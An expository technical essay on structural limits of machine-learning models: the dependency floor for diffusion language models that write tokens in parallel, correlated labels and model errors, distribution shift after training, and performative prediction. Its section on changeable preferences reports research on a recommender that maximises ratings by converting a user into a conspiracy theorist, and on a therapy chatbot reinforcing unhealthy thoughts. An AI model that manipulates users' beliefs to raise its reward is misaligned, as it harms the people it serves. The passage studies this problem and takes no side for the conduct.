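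The general result takes one step. Let $p$ be the true distribution of the tokens $Y_1,\dots,Y_k$ together, given the context $c$. Let $p_i$ be the true distribution of token $i$ alone, and $q_i$ the network's output for it. Multiplying and dividing by the product of the $p_i$ inside the logarithm gives

$$D\Big(p\,\Big\|\,\prod_i q_i\Big)=\underbrace{E\Big[\log\frac{p(Y_1,\dots,Y_k)}{\prod_i p_i(Y_i)}\Big]}_{\text{conditional total correlation}}+\sum_i D(p_i\,\|\,q_i).$$

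A perfect network makes the last sum zero, but the conditional total correlation does not involve the network at all. It equals

$$C=\sum_i H(Y_i\mid c)-H(Y_1,\dots,Y_k\mid c),$$

where $H$ is the entropy. In the example, each token has an entropy of one bit, and so does the pair, so $C=1+1-1=1$ bit. $C$ is a structural gap, and the sum over tokens is the part that a better network can remove.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Learning of Non-Autoregressive Transformers*, proved that when a translation model writes a whole sentence in one step, its loss cannot fall below $C$, whatever its parameters or training method. They also compared such models with one-token-at-a-time models on four datasets, two of which they constructed to have less dependency. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

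| Dataset | Estimated $C$ (bits) | BLEU, one token at a time | BLEU, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 2.50 | 27.11 | 11.79 |
| English–Romanian | 2.20 | 33.70 | 23.72 |
| Synthetic B | 1.51 | 20.97 | 15.31 |
| Synthetic A | 0.92 | 26.96 | 26.61 |

Four datasets are few, and BLEU gaps aren't strictly comparable between datasets, but the gap nearly vanishes where the dependency is weakest.

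Huang and colleagues also explain why the most successful training methods for these models gave them a poor likelihood. One method, distillation, replaces the human translations with those of an ordinary translation model. This leaves fewer acceptable translations of each sentence, so there is less dependency between words for the model to miss. In their experiments, a model trained with distillation and a related technique translated better than one trained by maximum likelihood, although its perplexity was about ten times as high. As at the fork in the lane, the best-fitting wrong model is not the most useful one here. In the example of the two cities, a model that gives 99% to "New" and 99% to "York" writes a real city 98% of the time, but its loss is 5.7 bits above the minimum, compared with one bit for the best-fitting model that treats the words as independent.

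### How much dependency there is in practice

Asadov and colleagues measured the dependency in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using blocks of four adjacent tokens from English prose and Python code. One run of the network gives the entropy of each token separately. To estimate the joint entropy, they filled in each block one token at a time, in 64 random orders, and added up the entropies at each step. The table gives the average difference in bits.

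| Model | Text on both sides of the block | Everything after the block start blank |
|---|---|---|
| Dream-Coder 7B, base | 1.70 | 4.90 |
| Dream-Coder 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.54 | 2.54 |
| LLaDA 8B, base | 1.78 | 5.47 |
| LLaDA 8B, instruction-tuned | 1.67 | 5.03 |

A difference of five bits means that writing the block in one step typically gives a continuation only 1/32 of the probability it would have if the same model wrote one token at a time. The difference is much larger for longer blocks. For the two base models, it is 8 to 9 bits for eight tokens with text on both sides and 16 to 18 bits without.

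These figures are probably too low. On a subset of blocks, the actual values for the base models were typically 0.4 to 1.1 bits higher on prose and when the rest of the text was blank, because filling in the blanks in different orders produces slightly different distributions. For the instruction-tuned Dream model on prose, the difference was 4 to 6 bits, so its low averages mean little. The figures also describe each model's own distribution over text, not the true one.

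Real systems, however, usually write several tokens in one step only when the network is confident about each of them, and if a token is nearly certain, knowing the others adds little information about it. Four yes-or-no positions that the network predicts with 90% confidence can share at most 1.4 bits, and at 95% confidence the maximum falls to 0.9. Confidence limits the dependency but doesn't determine it. Four ordinary coin tosses have $C=0$, but if someone arranges four coins at random so that exactly two show heads, $C=4-\log_2 6\approx1.4$ bits, even though each coin still has a 50% chance of showing heads. For three of the four language models, the best prediction of the dependency from the separate probabilities was off by about one bit.

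The errors also appear in the models' output. *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs* (2025) describes how LLaDA can write "brain brain" because "brain" is a reasonable word at either of two neighbouring positions. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA and Dream, a related general-purpose model, did poorly on mathematics and programming when limited to a few steps.

*Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the structure is responsible. The same LLaDA network had much worse perplexity when it filled in all the blanks at once than when it filled them in one by one. The network had learned the dependencies between words, but drawing each word separately discarded them. Li and colleagues call this a "structural misspecification" that even a network of infinite capacity could not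 overcome.

A network can't practically output a probability for every combination of tokens, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already gives 2.5 billion possible pairs. Li and colleagues multiply the network's separate probabilities by a second, compact distribution that represents which tokens go together, and rescale the result to sum to one. Training this extra layer took about three GPU-hours and left the original network unchanged. With only 64 steps, the layer raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 34.0% to 56.4%.

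### Larger diffusion models

Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared eight diffusion models of up to 100 billion parameters with ordinary language models on 58 benchmarks. The diffusion models generally scored lower than ordinary models of similar size. Most of the diffusion models generate text in blocks, filling in each block's tokens in parallel, and those that came closest to ordinary models typically used small blocks. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from an intrinsic limit of the architecture and not just a lack of capacity.

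The theorem supports that conclusion for any fixed set of tokens, but the benchmark results are harder to interpret. These are the scores of two models from the LLaDA2 family at three block sizes:

| Test and model | 32 tokens | 64 tokens | 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 16 billion parameters | 94.2 | 94.3 | 89.1 |
| GSM8K, 100 billion parameters | 96.4 | 96.1 | 62.9 |
| MATH500, 16 billion parameters | 93.7 | 93.1 | 89.8 |
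| MATH500, 100 billion parameters | 97.6 | 96.4 | 95.0 |

Despite its size, the larger model lost 33 points on GSM8K. But it lost fewer than three on MATH500, a harder set of problems, and neither model lost much when the block size rose from 32 to 64 tokens. Lost dependencies alone are unlikely to explain such an uneven pattern. The models accepted only tokens above a confidence threshold, so the block size set the number of candidate tokens, not the number generated at once. Blocks of 128 may have caused some other problem, for example by differing too much from the blocks used in training. Differences in training also complicate the comparison with ordinary models.

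Scale might help indirectly, because a better network predicts more tokens with high confidence and can safely generate more of them together. Zhong and colleagues found that the 100-billion-parameter model generated more tokens per step when its answer was correct, and they suggest that more capable models will therefore be faster. But the same pattern would appear if easy questions led to answers that were both confident and correct.

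### Fewer tokens per step, or later corrections

The floor applies to tokens written in the same step, so the simplest remedy is to write fewer tokens per step. With one token per step, $C$ is zero but the speed advantage is gone. As a compromise, *Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) proposes finding groups of nearly independent tokens and writing only those together. Such groups are common in practice. The tokens that Zhong and colleagues' model most often wrote together were punctuation, line breaks and stock phrases.

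Another remedy is to write quickly and correct the text afterwards. Zhong and colleagues trained the 16-billion-parameter model to revise tokens that it had already written, and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks:

| Method | Average score | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 71.5 | 3.3 |
| Editing in a separate run of the network | 73.3 | 1.1 |
| Editing while writing | 72.6 | 3.2 |
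| Editing while writing, with looser thresholds | 68.9 | 6.0 |

Editing gave the best score when it ran at about a third of the original speed. It still scored slightly better than the original when it ran at nearly the same speed. The editing model had trained on 308,000 additional examples, which may account for some of the improvement.

Editing doesn't automatically restore the lost dependencies. A model that has written "New Angeles" gets a real city if it revises one word given the other. But if it revises both at once, "Angeles" implies "Los" and "New" implies "York", so it writes "Los York". Revising both words again gives "New Angeles", and the cycle repeats for ever. Zhong and colleagues prove that editing settles on a single distribution if the tokens influence each other weakly enough, but these two words influence each other too strongly. To prove that editing settles on the correct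 distribution, they also assume that tokens revised in the same step are independent given the rest of the text, which is a version of the original assumption.

A change in structure can remove the floor while still producing several tokens per step. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding*, Draxler, Geyer and colleagues (2026) draw a random input for each position before running the network. The network then computes each token from the random inputs for that position and all earlier ones in the block. If the first random input leads to "New", the network also uses that input to compute the second token, so it can produce "York". The tokens are independent only given the random inputs, and this no longer restricts what the model can write.

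Draxler and colleagues train this model with the ordinary next-token loss and a second loss. For the second, an ordinary language model determines which random inputs would have produced the tokens in a training text, and the same network learns to reconstruct the tokens from those inputs in blocks of 16. A version with 1.3 billion parameters matched or exceeded an identically trained ordinary model on mathematics, programming and instruction-following, and was 2.3 to 5.7 times as fast. Between 80 million and 3 billion parameters, the speedup grew with model size according to a power law. Scale therefore helps here once the structure permits dependence, although the largest model tested was small by current standards.

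### Many labels from the same people

Training by maximum likelihood usually multiplies the probabilities of all the examples, as if they were independent. But preference labels from one person are correlated, because that person may like long answers or tend to skim. Texts from the same author or website are correlated too.

Suppose every label has variance $\sigma^2$, any two labels from the same rater have correlation $\rho$, and different raters are independent. The variance of the sum of $m$ labels from one rater contains $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, so their average has variance

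$$\frac{m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The $m$ labels therefore carry as much information about the average as

$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent labels. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave this formula for the effective sample size in 1965, and Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, apply it to answers from language models. With a correlation of 0.1 and 100 labels from each of 1,000 raters, each rater's labels are worth about 9.2 independent ones. The whole dataset of 100,000 labels is then worth about 9,200.

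| Raters | Labels from each | Total labels | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 9,200 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 9,900 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 52,600 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Collecting ten times as many labels from the same raters adds only 8% more information, because one rater's labels carry at most as much information as $1/\rho=10$ independent labels. Spreading the original 100,000 labels over ten times as many raters increases the information almost sixfold.

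Ignoring the correlation mainly distorts estimates of uncertainty. Suppose 50.5% of the 100,000 labels favour a friendlier style of answer. A standard test would put this 3.2 standard errors from an even split, which would be taken as a clear preference. The correct standard error is 3.3 times as large, so the result is less than one standard error from an even split and could easily be chance. A Bayesian neural network that assumed independent labels would be overconfident for the same reason.

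Correlation between labels doesn't change the expected value of the average log-probability, so with enough raters, maximum likelihood converges to the same best-fitting model as it would with independent labels. However, it needs more labels to get equally close to that model.

Counting every label equally gives the right estimate of people's preferences on average only if the number of labels each person gives is unrelated to what they prefer. If a small group of professional annotators supplies half the labels and likes formal answers, the model will overestimate how much people prefer formality, and more labels from the same mix of people will not correct this. Even when the estimate is right on average, counting every label equally is inefficient. A rater with 1,000 labels gets ten times the influence of a rater with 100, but provides only about 8% more information.

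Correlated labels can also make a model look better than it is. If developers choose test labels at random, most of the test raters will also have labeled training data. A network that can predict who the rater is, perhaps from the topics of the prompts, may do well on the test by learning individual habits that don't apply to anyone else. Developers can avoid this by putting each rater's labels entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.

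A larger network does not add raters, and it may learn their individual habits more easily. Developers can improve the model's structure by giving each rater separate parameters, since much of the correlation among a rater's ratings disappears once the model accounts for that rater's tendencies. Predictions for new people will still depend on how many raters there were.

### Asking the same model many times

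People often combine several answers in the hope that the errors will cancel. If the errors of $N$ answers have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the formula for raters also gives the variance of their average:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\big[1+(N-1)\rho\big]=\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N}.$$

Only the last term shrinks as $N$ grows. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses this to explain why adding more agents does not necessarily make a majority decision reliable. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that, with a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts at a problem are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and an unlimited number to only 3.3.

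Repeated answers from one model are correlated even though the software draws each one separately. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on 70% of questions. On the other 30%, it has a 20% chance of answering correctly and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. A single answer is then correct 69% of the time. Taking the most common of many answers raises accuracy only to 70%, because the wrong answer is the most common one on the second group of questions. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states this limit in general form and reports measured correlations between 0.53 and 0.97.

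Fortuna and Bertalanič tested averaging on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. For each question, a model's answers varied independently around its typical answer. But the typical answer was often far off, and these shared errors made up about 91% of the variance. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the answers had also been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

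When copies of a model debated, three rounds of discussion reduced the disagreement within a team by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. Someone who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have become much more confident without good reason.

### Asking different models

Models from different companies also make correlated errors, though using them should help more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models. On one collection of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another collection, the figures were 42% and 13%.

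Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, tended to make more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This suggests that scale makes the independence assumption less accurate.

Part of this pattern may come from the tests. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so models that share no training data could still agree more often than random guessers. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute. If the key is wrong for 3% of questions, those questions account for at most 7.5% of the errors of a model that scores 60%, but up to 30% of the errors of a model that scores 90%. Two excellent models would agree on such questions because both gave the correct answer, and both would be marked wrong.

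Correlated errors matter when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that strong models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker ones, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. The overestimate was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found a similar problem in forecasting. Three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, estimated the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which would make three people equivalent to about two to two and a half independent ones.

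The models share less bias than the figure of 0.77 suggests. Spiro defines the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who know nothing and always say roughly 50% would both have an error of about −0.5 whenever the event happens and +0.5 whenever it doesn't, so their errors would be almost perfectly correlated even if they shared no bias. Some of the correlation between the models must likewise come from outcomes that none of them could predict. Human forecasters on the same site had about half the models' squared error, so many of the outcomes were predictable, but the humans could follow the news, while the models had only a description of each question.

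In a more recent study, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models fail together.

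The vote was more accurate than a typical model, since the 15 models averaged 75% and only four beat the vote. But if 15 models of that accuracy made independent errors, a majority would be right about 98% of the time, so correlation removed most of the possible benefit. The weaker models also lowered the vote's accuracy, because the least accurate scored only 58% and its answers counted as much as the best model's. Manrique and colleagues add that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which they take to mean that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence, because with four options per question, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

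Weighting the votes could help, but the weights also have to account for correlation. *Hidden Clones* (2026) points out that a large family of closely related models may provide little more information than one model, although a simple vote counts every member. Ten variants of the same original could outvote five other models, even though their ten votes really amount to one. The paper's remedy is to hold a vote within each family and then count one vote per family. This works best when the families differ in size and each is right more often than not.

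Mixing models has a limited benefit even when they are about equally good. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, combining five such models reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one model, but no mixture did better than the most accurate model available.

Scale therefore makes each model wrong less often, but it seems to make the remaining errors more alike. The first effect can easily matter more, since two models that are each wrong on 5% of questions cannot share errors on more than 5%. But when errors are alike, a second model provides less protection than its own accuracy suggests. If all the models give the same wrong answer, they agree just as they would if they were all right, and only outside evidence, such as the text of the law, can reveal the mistake.

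## Stationarity when the world or the people change

A model without false independence assumptions can still fail if the world changes after training. Anyone who uses a trained model assumes stationarity, meaning that the relation learned from past data also holds where the model is used.

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of change. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and output stays the same, as when a hospital starts to see older patients. Under concept shift, that relation changes, as when the hospital switches to a more sensitive test. If we write the joint distribution as $p(x)\,p(y|x)$, covariate shift changes $p(x)$ and concept shift changes $p(y|x)$. A more expressive model can help a lot with covariate shift, but not with concept shift.

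### When only the inputs change

The straight line that best fits $y=x^2$ between −1 and 1 is flat. If all later inputs fall between 0 and 1, its mean squared error is 16 times that of the best line for that range.

Importance weighting corrects this. If $p(x)$ is the density of the training inputs and $q(x)$ the density where people will use the model, the analyst multiplies each example's loss $\ell$ by $q(x)/p(x)$. On average this gives the loss on the new inputs:

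$$E_p\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x)\right]=\int q(x)\,\ell(x)\,dx=E_q[\ell(x)].$$

In the example, positive inputs get a weight of 2 and negative inputs a weight of 0, so the weighted fit finds the right line, $-1/6+x$.

A quadratic model has no need for the weights. It learns $x^2$ from either range, and weighting merely discards half the data, which doubles the estimation error. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, established the general rule for large samples. Weighting can help when the model is misspecified, but ordinary maximum likelihood is the better choice when the model is well specified. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short explanation. If $\theta^*$ is the true parameter, then at every input $x$

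$$E[\log p_{\theta^*}(y|x)]-E[\log p_\theta(y|x)]=D\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x)\big)\ge 0.$$

The true parameter has the lowest expected loss at each input, so it also has the lowest average loss however often each input occurs. A misspecified model must make errors at some inputs, and how often each input occurs determines which ones.

This is a real advantage of expressive models. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, argue that large modern models make many problems approximately well specified. They prove that with $n$ training examples, the excess loss of maximum likelihood on the new inputs is at most proportional to

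$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(I_T I_S^{-1})}{n},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. $I_S$ and $I_T$ are the Fisher information of the training inputs and the new inputs, which measures how precisely data from each source would determine the parameters. They also prove that no other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. For a line through the origin, the trace is the ratio of the two mean squared inputs. If the new inputs are typically ten times as large as the training inputs, the analyst therefore needs 100 times as much data as without the shift.

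The theorem doesn't directly cover overparameterized networks. It requires an invertible $I_S$, but in such a network many different weights compute the same function. It also requires a sample size above a threshold that grows with the number of parameters. Ge and colleagues also cite a 2023 result that unweighted fitting can be suboptimal for a flexible nonparametric class, even when the class is well specified.

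Experiments suggest that weighting often has little lasting effect on deep networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish 5,000 images of cats from 5,000 of dogs, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they no longer clearly affected the share of test images classified as dogs. A network that can classify every training image correctly doesn't have to trade one error against another. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a theoretical account of this effect, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports a small replication.

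These results don't show that the weights were unnecessary. Byrd and Lipton weighted examples by class, which corrects for a change in how common each class is. If an image is equally likely to show a cat or a dog when both are equally common, it is 90% likely to show a dog when dogs are nine times as common. The right answer has changed, so the weights should have a lasting effect. In an experiment with ten classes, weighting improved accuracy on a changed mix of classes early in training, but the benefit later wore off. Penalizing large network weights restored part of the effect, and how much it restored depended on the size of the penalty.

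### Inputs outside the training region

Importance weighting can't help with inputs that never occur in training, because there are no examples to weight. Universal approximation applies only within a bounded region, and the training data cover only part of the possible inputs.

If the training inputs for the noiseless parabola lie between −1 and 1, the function $x^2$ fits perfectly, but so does a function that follows $x^2$ up to $x=1$ and then stays at 1. At $x=2$, the first predicts 4 and the second predicts 1. A large network can approximate either function, and the training loss is the same for both. A ReLU network with one input continues in a straight line beyond its last bend, so its error on the parabola eventually grows without limit.

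The quadratic model predicts 4 because its fixed form happens to be right. Outside the training region, a correct structural assumption therefore helps prediction more than flexibility does, but a wrong one can cause very large errors.

### When the relation changes

Suppose that an antibiotic cures 90% of patients until the bacteria become resistant, and then cures 50%. A model that fits the past perfectly still predicts 90%. Its average loss is now

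$$-\tfrac12\ln 0.9-\tfrac12\ln 0.1\approx1.20\text{ nats},$$

while the lowest possible loss is $\ln 2\approx0.69$. The model loses about 0.51 nats per patient, and a larger network fitted to the same records would lose just as much.

If nothing in a patient's record indicates resistance, no function of the record can distinguish the two situations. A cautious forecaster could predict about 71.5% and lose 0.10 nats per patient in either situation. Any other single prediction loses more in one of them.

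New outcomes reveal the change quickly. Once the cure rate has fallen from 90% to 50%, each result adds an average of 0.51 nats of evidence for the new rate over the old one, so ten patients typically give odds of about 165 to one. But a model that treats all its data as coming from one stationary process adjusts slowly. With 1,000 old patients and 100 new ones, it estimates a cure rate of 86%. To do better, it has to give recent cases more weight or include the possibility of a change.

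### Language models after their training cutoff

Text changes in both ways, since new topics appear and old questions get new answers. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured the combined effect on early language models. They trained one model on text up to September 2017 and another on an equal amount of text that included 2018 and 2019, then tested both on articles from those two years. The outdated model's perplexity was 6% higher on one news collection, 16% higher on another and 8% higher on scientific abstracts. The gap was wider for more recent articles.

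A model with about 60% more parameters had 5.5% lower perplexity, but it became outdated at the same rate. By late 2019, the smaller model with recent data was better than the larger one without it. A 60% increase in size is small by current standards, so this result alone is weak evidence about the effect of much greater scale.

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on 114 monthly collections of web text from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models on the first month and then updated them month by month. The table gives the extra loss per token, in nats, compared with a model of the same size trained on all the months together.

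| Parameters and total training | Text from the latest training month | Text from later months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 220 billion tokens | 0.026 | 0.154 |
| 3 billion, 220 billion tokens | 0.027 | 0.161 |
| 3 billion, 440 billion tokens | −0.011 | 0.145 |

Tripling the number of parameters did not reduce the extra loss on later text. Doubling the training data reduced it slightly, but improved performance on current text by more. The larger models still had lower losses overall, but they gained about as much from up-to-date text as the smaller ones did.

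Updating the models helped much more than making them larger. When half of each month's training text came from earlier months, the models roughly matched a series retrained from scratch every two years, using 2.6 times less computation. The best mixture of old and new text depended on the subject. Older text helped with mathematics questions and documentation for NumPy, a long-established programming library, but hurt with documentation for PyTorch, which is newer and changes faster. Updating may not repair all the damage from outdated data. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) cites a study of eight tasks in which continued pretraining repaired only part of it.

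More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of web text and tested it on the other years. The extra loss grew with the gap between the years, and the models transferred less well to later years than to earlier ones. Some of the difference in text between years comes from how the text is collected. In 2017, for example, the organisation behind all three of their text collections greatly expanded the range of websites it covered.

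They also tested two GPT-5.6 models on dated questions. Accuracy fell in later years on a task about scientific citations but rose on questions about the news. The news questions end in 2020, so outdated knowledge can't explain that rise, and the questions or the text available about them must have changed. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, one year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years did. A benchmark that pools many years can therefore be misleading even when the model stays fixed.

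More capable models don't necessarily stay accurate for longer. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), which studies questions about changing laws, describes earlier work in which newer models were more capable, but their performance on questions about the future often declined faster. It also reports that language models tend to repeat outdated medical conclusions because their training text contains so much older literature.

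### Hotel searches from a later period

Flexible models can do worse than simple ones when the data shift. Xiao and Jia trained choice models on hotel searches and tested them on later searches from the same site. These are the test losses:

| Model | Expedia | Trivago |
|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | 2.657 | 2.640 |
| DeepMNL | 3.080 | 2.475 |
| RUMnet | 2.667 | 2.444 |
| DeepSets | 2.911 | 2.418 |
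| DeepHalo | 2.959 | 2.414 |
| TCNet | 2.691 | 2.410 |
| Consideration circuit, 63 units | 2.598 | 2.433 |

All five deep networks beat the logit on Trivago, whose records cover only six days, but all five did worse than the eight-parameter logit on Expedia. To measure how much the searches had changed, Xiao and Jia trained a classifier to tell earlier searches from later ones. Its area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.84 on Expedia and 0.56 on Trivago.

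The structure of the models mattered more here than their size. Shrinking two of the networks to about 1,500 parameters did not bring their loss below the logit's, and enlarging the circuits to 44,000 parameters did not make them worse. In a separate set of runs, replacing DeepHalo's final softmax with a circuit, which makes the choice in several stages, lowered its average Expedia loss from 2.83 to 2.64.

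The evidence that temporal shift caused the reversal is suggestive at best. The two sites differ in other ways, and the classifier detects changes in the searches, not in how people choose between hotels. Results on Expedia also varied a lot between training runs, and the difference between RUMnet and the logit was well within that variation. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that a more expressive model will perform better on later data.

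### Predictions that change what they predict

Sometimes the model's predictions cause the shift. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In a simple version, applicants are either risky ($x=1$) or safe ($x=-1$). The bank predicts a default probability of $\frac12+\theta x$, and the true probability is

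$$\tfrac12+\mu x+\varepsilon\theta x,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the feedback. Let $\mu=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$. Before the bank uses a model, 70% of risky applicants default. The bank learns this figure and sets its interest rates accordingly, and the default rate rises to 75%. Retraining on the new data raises the prediction to 75% and the default rate to 76.25%. Each round gives $\theta_{\text{new}}=\mu+\varepsilon\theta_{\text{old}}$, which settles at

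$$\theta=\frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon}\approx0.267,$$

or a default rate of 76.7% that matches the prediction. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

The model class contained the correct probabilities at every round, so a larger network would have made the same predictions. The stable model also has a higher loss than some inaccurate models. If the bank predicts that 90% of risky applicants will default, 80% do. This forecast is ten percentage points too high, but its mean squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable model, because defaults are easier to predict when the default rate is closer to 100%. An algorithm that minimised the loss while accounting for its own influence on defaults would therefore choose an inaccurate forecast that pushed more of the risky applicants into default.

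Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function is suitably curved. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, removes any limit on expressiveness by allowing practically every prediction function. In one example, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video and promotes the videos with high predictions. If $s$ is the watch time that doesn't depend on the prediction, $\beta$ the strength of the feedback and $\delta$ a penalty on large predictions, retraining gives

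$$f_{\text{new}}=\frac{s+\beta f_{\text{old}}}{1+\delta}.$$

For positive feedback, this converges only if $\beta<1+\delta$. Take a video with $s=1$ minute and no penalty. With $\beta=0.5$, the prediction settles at two minutes. With $\beta=1$, it grows by a minute every round, even though the network fits each round's data perfectly. Adding a penalty of $\delta=0.5$ when $\beta=1$ makes the prediction settle at two minutes, but people then watch for three.

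If $\beta$ is the same for every video, the predictions remain proportional to $s$ and still rank the videos correctly. If $\beta$ differs between videos, the ranking can be wrong. Without a penalty, the prediction for a video with $s=0.8$ and $\beta=0.7$ settles at 2.67 minutes, so it ranks above a video with $s=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, whose prediction settles at 2 minutes.

The feedback can at least be measured in this model. If successive predictions are 1, 1.5 and 1.75 minutes, the second change is half the first, so $\beta=0.5$ and $s=1$. But the calculation works only if nothing else changes. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that seasons, policies and markets usually change the data at the same time as the model does. Hardt acknowledges that when $s$ and $\beta$ can vary over time, the calculation cannot identify the feedback without further assumptions.

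Existing users can also be a poor guide to new ones. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which the people in the sample behave as the model predicts, while the wider population does the opposite. The sample then makes the model look accurate when it isn't.

### Preferences that a system can change

An AI system can also influence what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a recommender system that can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist. The user's original self rates being shown conspiracy content at −100, but the converted self rates it at +100. Over ten steps, a system that always shows this content collects

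$$-100+9\times100=800.$$

If the system maximises the sum of the ratings the user gives at each step, its best policy over more than two steps is to influence the user. Predicting the user's reactions more accurately only makes the system better at influencing them.

One could instead rate everything by the user's initial preferences. The system would then not draw the original user into conspiracy theories, but it would keep showing them to someone who already believed in them. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example of a therapy chatbot that reinforces a patient's unhealthy thought patterns because the patient initially endorsed them.

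Researchers can make the prediction problem stationary by including the user's state of mind in the model. A network could then learn how each action changes that state, and how the user in each state would rate the result. But this doesn't determine which ratings the system should maximise. Carroll and colleagues note that the same mathematical structure can describe both influence that seems harmful and influence that seems welcome. They compare eight ways of defining the objective, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is so restrictive that the system often does nothing. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

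### Dates, documents and longer context

For many of these examples, the optimist can fairly reply that the relation may only seem to change because an input is missing. When a hospital buys a new test, the share of positive results changes, but the relation can stay the same if the model's inputs include which test the hospital used. In symbols, $p(y|x)$ changes while $p(y|x,c)$ does not, where $c$ is the additional context.

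The answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes over time unless the question specifies a year. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which giving language models the date of each text improved their recall of facts that change over time. The paper also reports that models asked to ignore information from after a given date still recall later economic data, so stating a date doesn't reliably restrict them to what people knew then.

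Current documents can help an outdated model more than dates can. Lazaridou and colleagues looked at words that had become common only after the training period. The outdated model's perplexity was 695 when such a word first appeared in an article, but 76 the second time if the earlier mention was still in its context. If the earlier mention had dropped out of the context, the perplexity was over 2,700. In a separate test, a model trained on data up to the end of 2008 and one trained on data up to the end of 2009 did equally well on questions about 2009 news when they could read the article. A system that retrieves current documents can use this ability without retraining.

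Context can help even in the antibiotic example. A network trained on the histories of many drugs could learn how often resistance appears and how to recognise it from the latest results. Ten recent outcomes would then be enough to correct most of the error. Scale may well improve this adaptation, since a larger network can learn more varied patterns of change.

However, next year's date lies outside the training region, just as $x=2$ did for the parabola. A model can extend a seasonal pattern to that date, but it can't learn the result of an election that hasn't happened. Retrieval works only after someone has written down what changed, and learning from recent outcomes works only once they arrive. The network may also respond too slowly if resistance spreads in a way that no earlier drug's history resembles.

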